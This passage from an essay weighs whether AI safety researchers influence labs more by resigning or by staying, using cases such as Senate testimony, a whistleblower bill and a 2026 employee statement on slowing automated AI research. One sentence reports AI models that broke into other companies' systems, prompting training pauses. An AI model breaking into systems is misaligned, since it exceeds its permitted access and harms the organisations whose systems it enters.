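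A safety team can also lose influence without anyone resigning. In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported concern that the team would lose its independence, its access to the models and its ability to detect threats.

The opposing view is that people who leave can do more good outside. Some promote caution at a rival company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The founders could hardly have set that example from inside OpenAI. But the example was not the only cause, because the British government had also been pressing labs to publish such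 policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The founders also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, which added to the race that Coxon later condemned.

When safety researchers leave for a more careful lab, they concentrate the objectors in one place. This may have helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms, because its leaders were surrounded by people who agreed with them. It also left fewer objectors at the companies that accepted. If the most cautious staff all work for the one company that refuses, a customer with several possible suppliers loses little by buying from another.

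Former employees have had a clearer effect on what lawmakers know. In September 2024 Mitchell and William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about what they had seen inside the companies. Eight months later, a senator on the same committee introduced the proposed federal law to protect AI whistleblowers. Vice-President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues after leaving OpenAI. Current employees could not easily have done any of this, because their contracts restrict what they can disclose and their employers have their own lobbyists.

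Public departures sometimes change the company too. In July 2024 five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its promise of computing power for safety research. They probably would not have asked if Leike had left quietly. That September Altman left the company's safety committee, and OpenAI made it an independent body with the power to delay releases.

### Researchers who stayed

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to the statement, while they investigated models that had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls.

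This is the best recent case of current employees helping to win a change in how labs build AI. It was easy in some respects, because the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so staff were hardly defying their leaders, and the break-ins alone gave both companies reason to pause. The change was also brief, as OpenAI began training a model on 28 August that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

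Turner had a much harder task at Google, and failed. *Why I left Google DeepMind* recounts that Demis Hassabis afterwards insisted the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner had come to see staying as lending a good name to unreliable assurances.

Hubinger took a bleaker view of the risk but drew the opposite conclusion and stayed. He believes Anthropic is doing its best, and he leads a team whose work might reduce the danger. If he left, somebody less capable or less frank might take over. The argument is reasonable, but almost anyone in a senior job can make it, whatever the company does. It would be more convincing if people who stayed for this reason said in advance what would make them leave.

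Coxon's case suggests that researchers who leave and colleagues who stay can help each other. If Hubinger and Marks had not spoken, the public would have heard only from a pretraining researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic and had no documents. Coxon, in turn, gave them more reason to say plainly that day what they believed about their employer's prospects. Sharma, who had been more senior than Coxon but had no comparable public support from colleagues, reached less than a hundredth of the audience.

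For a researcher opposed to a particular contract, when to resign matters as much as whether to resign. Employees who resign can rarely return, which favours waiting while managers are still deciding. Staying is less useful once the company has signed, because most researchers cannot see the later stages of classified work and may have nothing new to tell the public if they leave a year afterwards.
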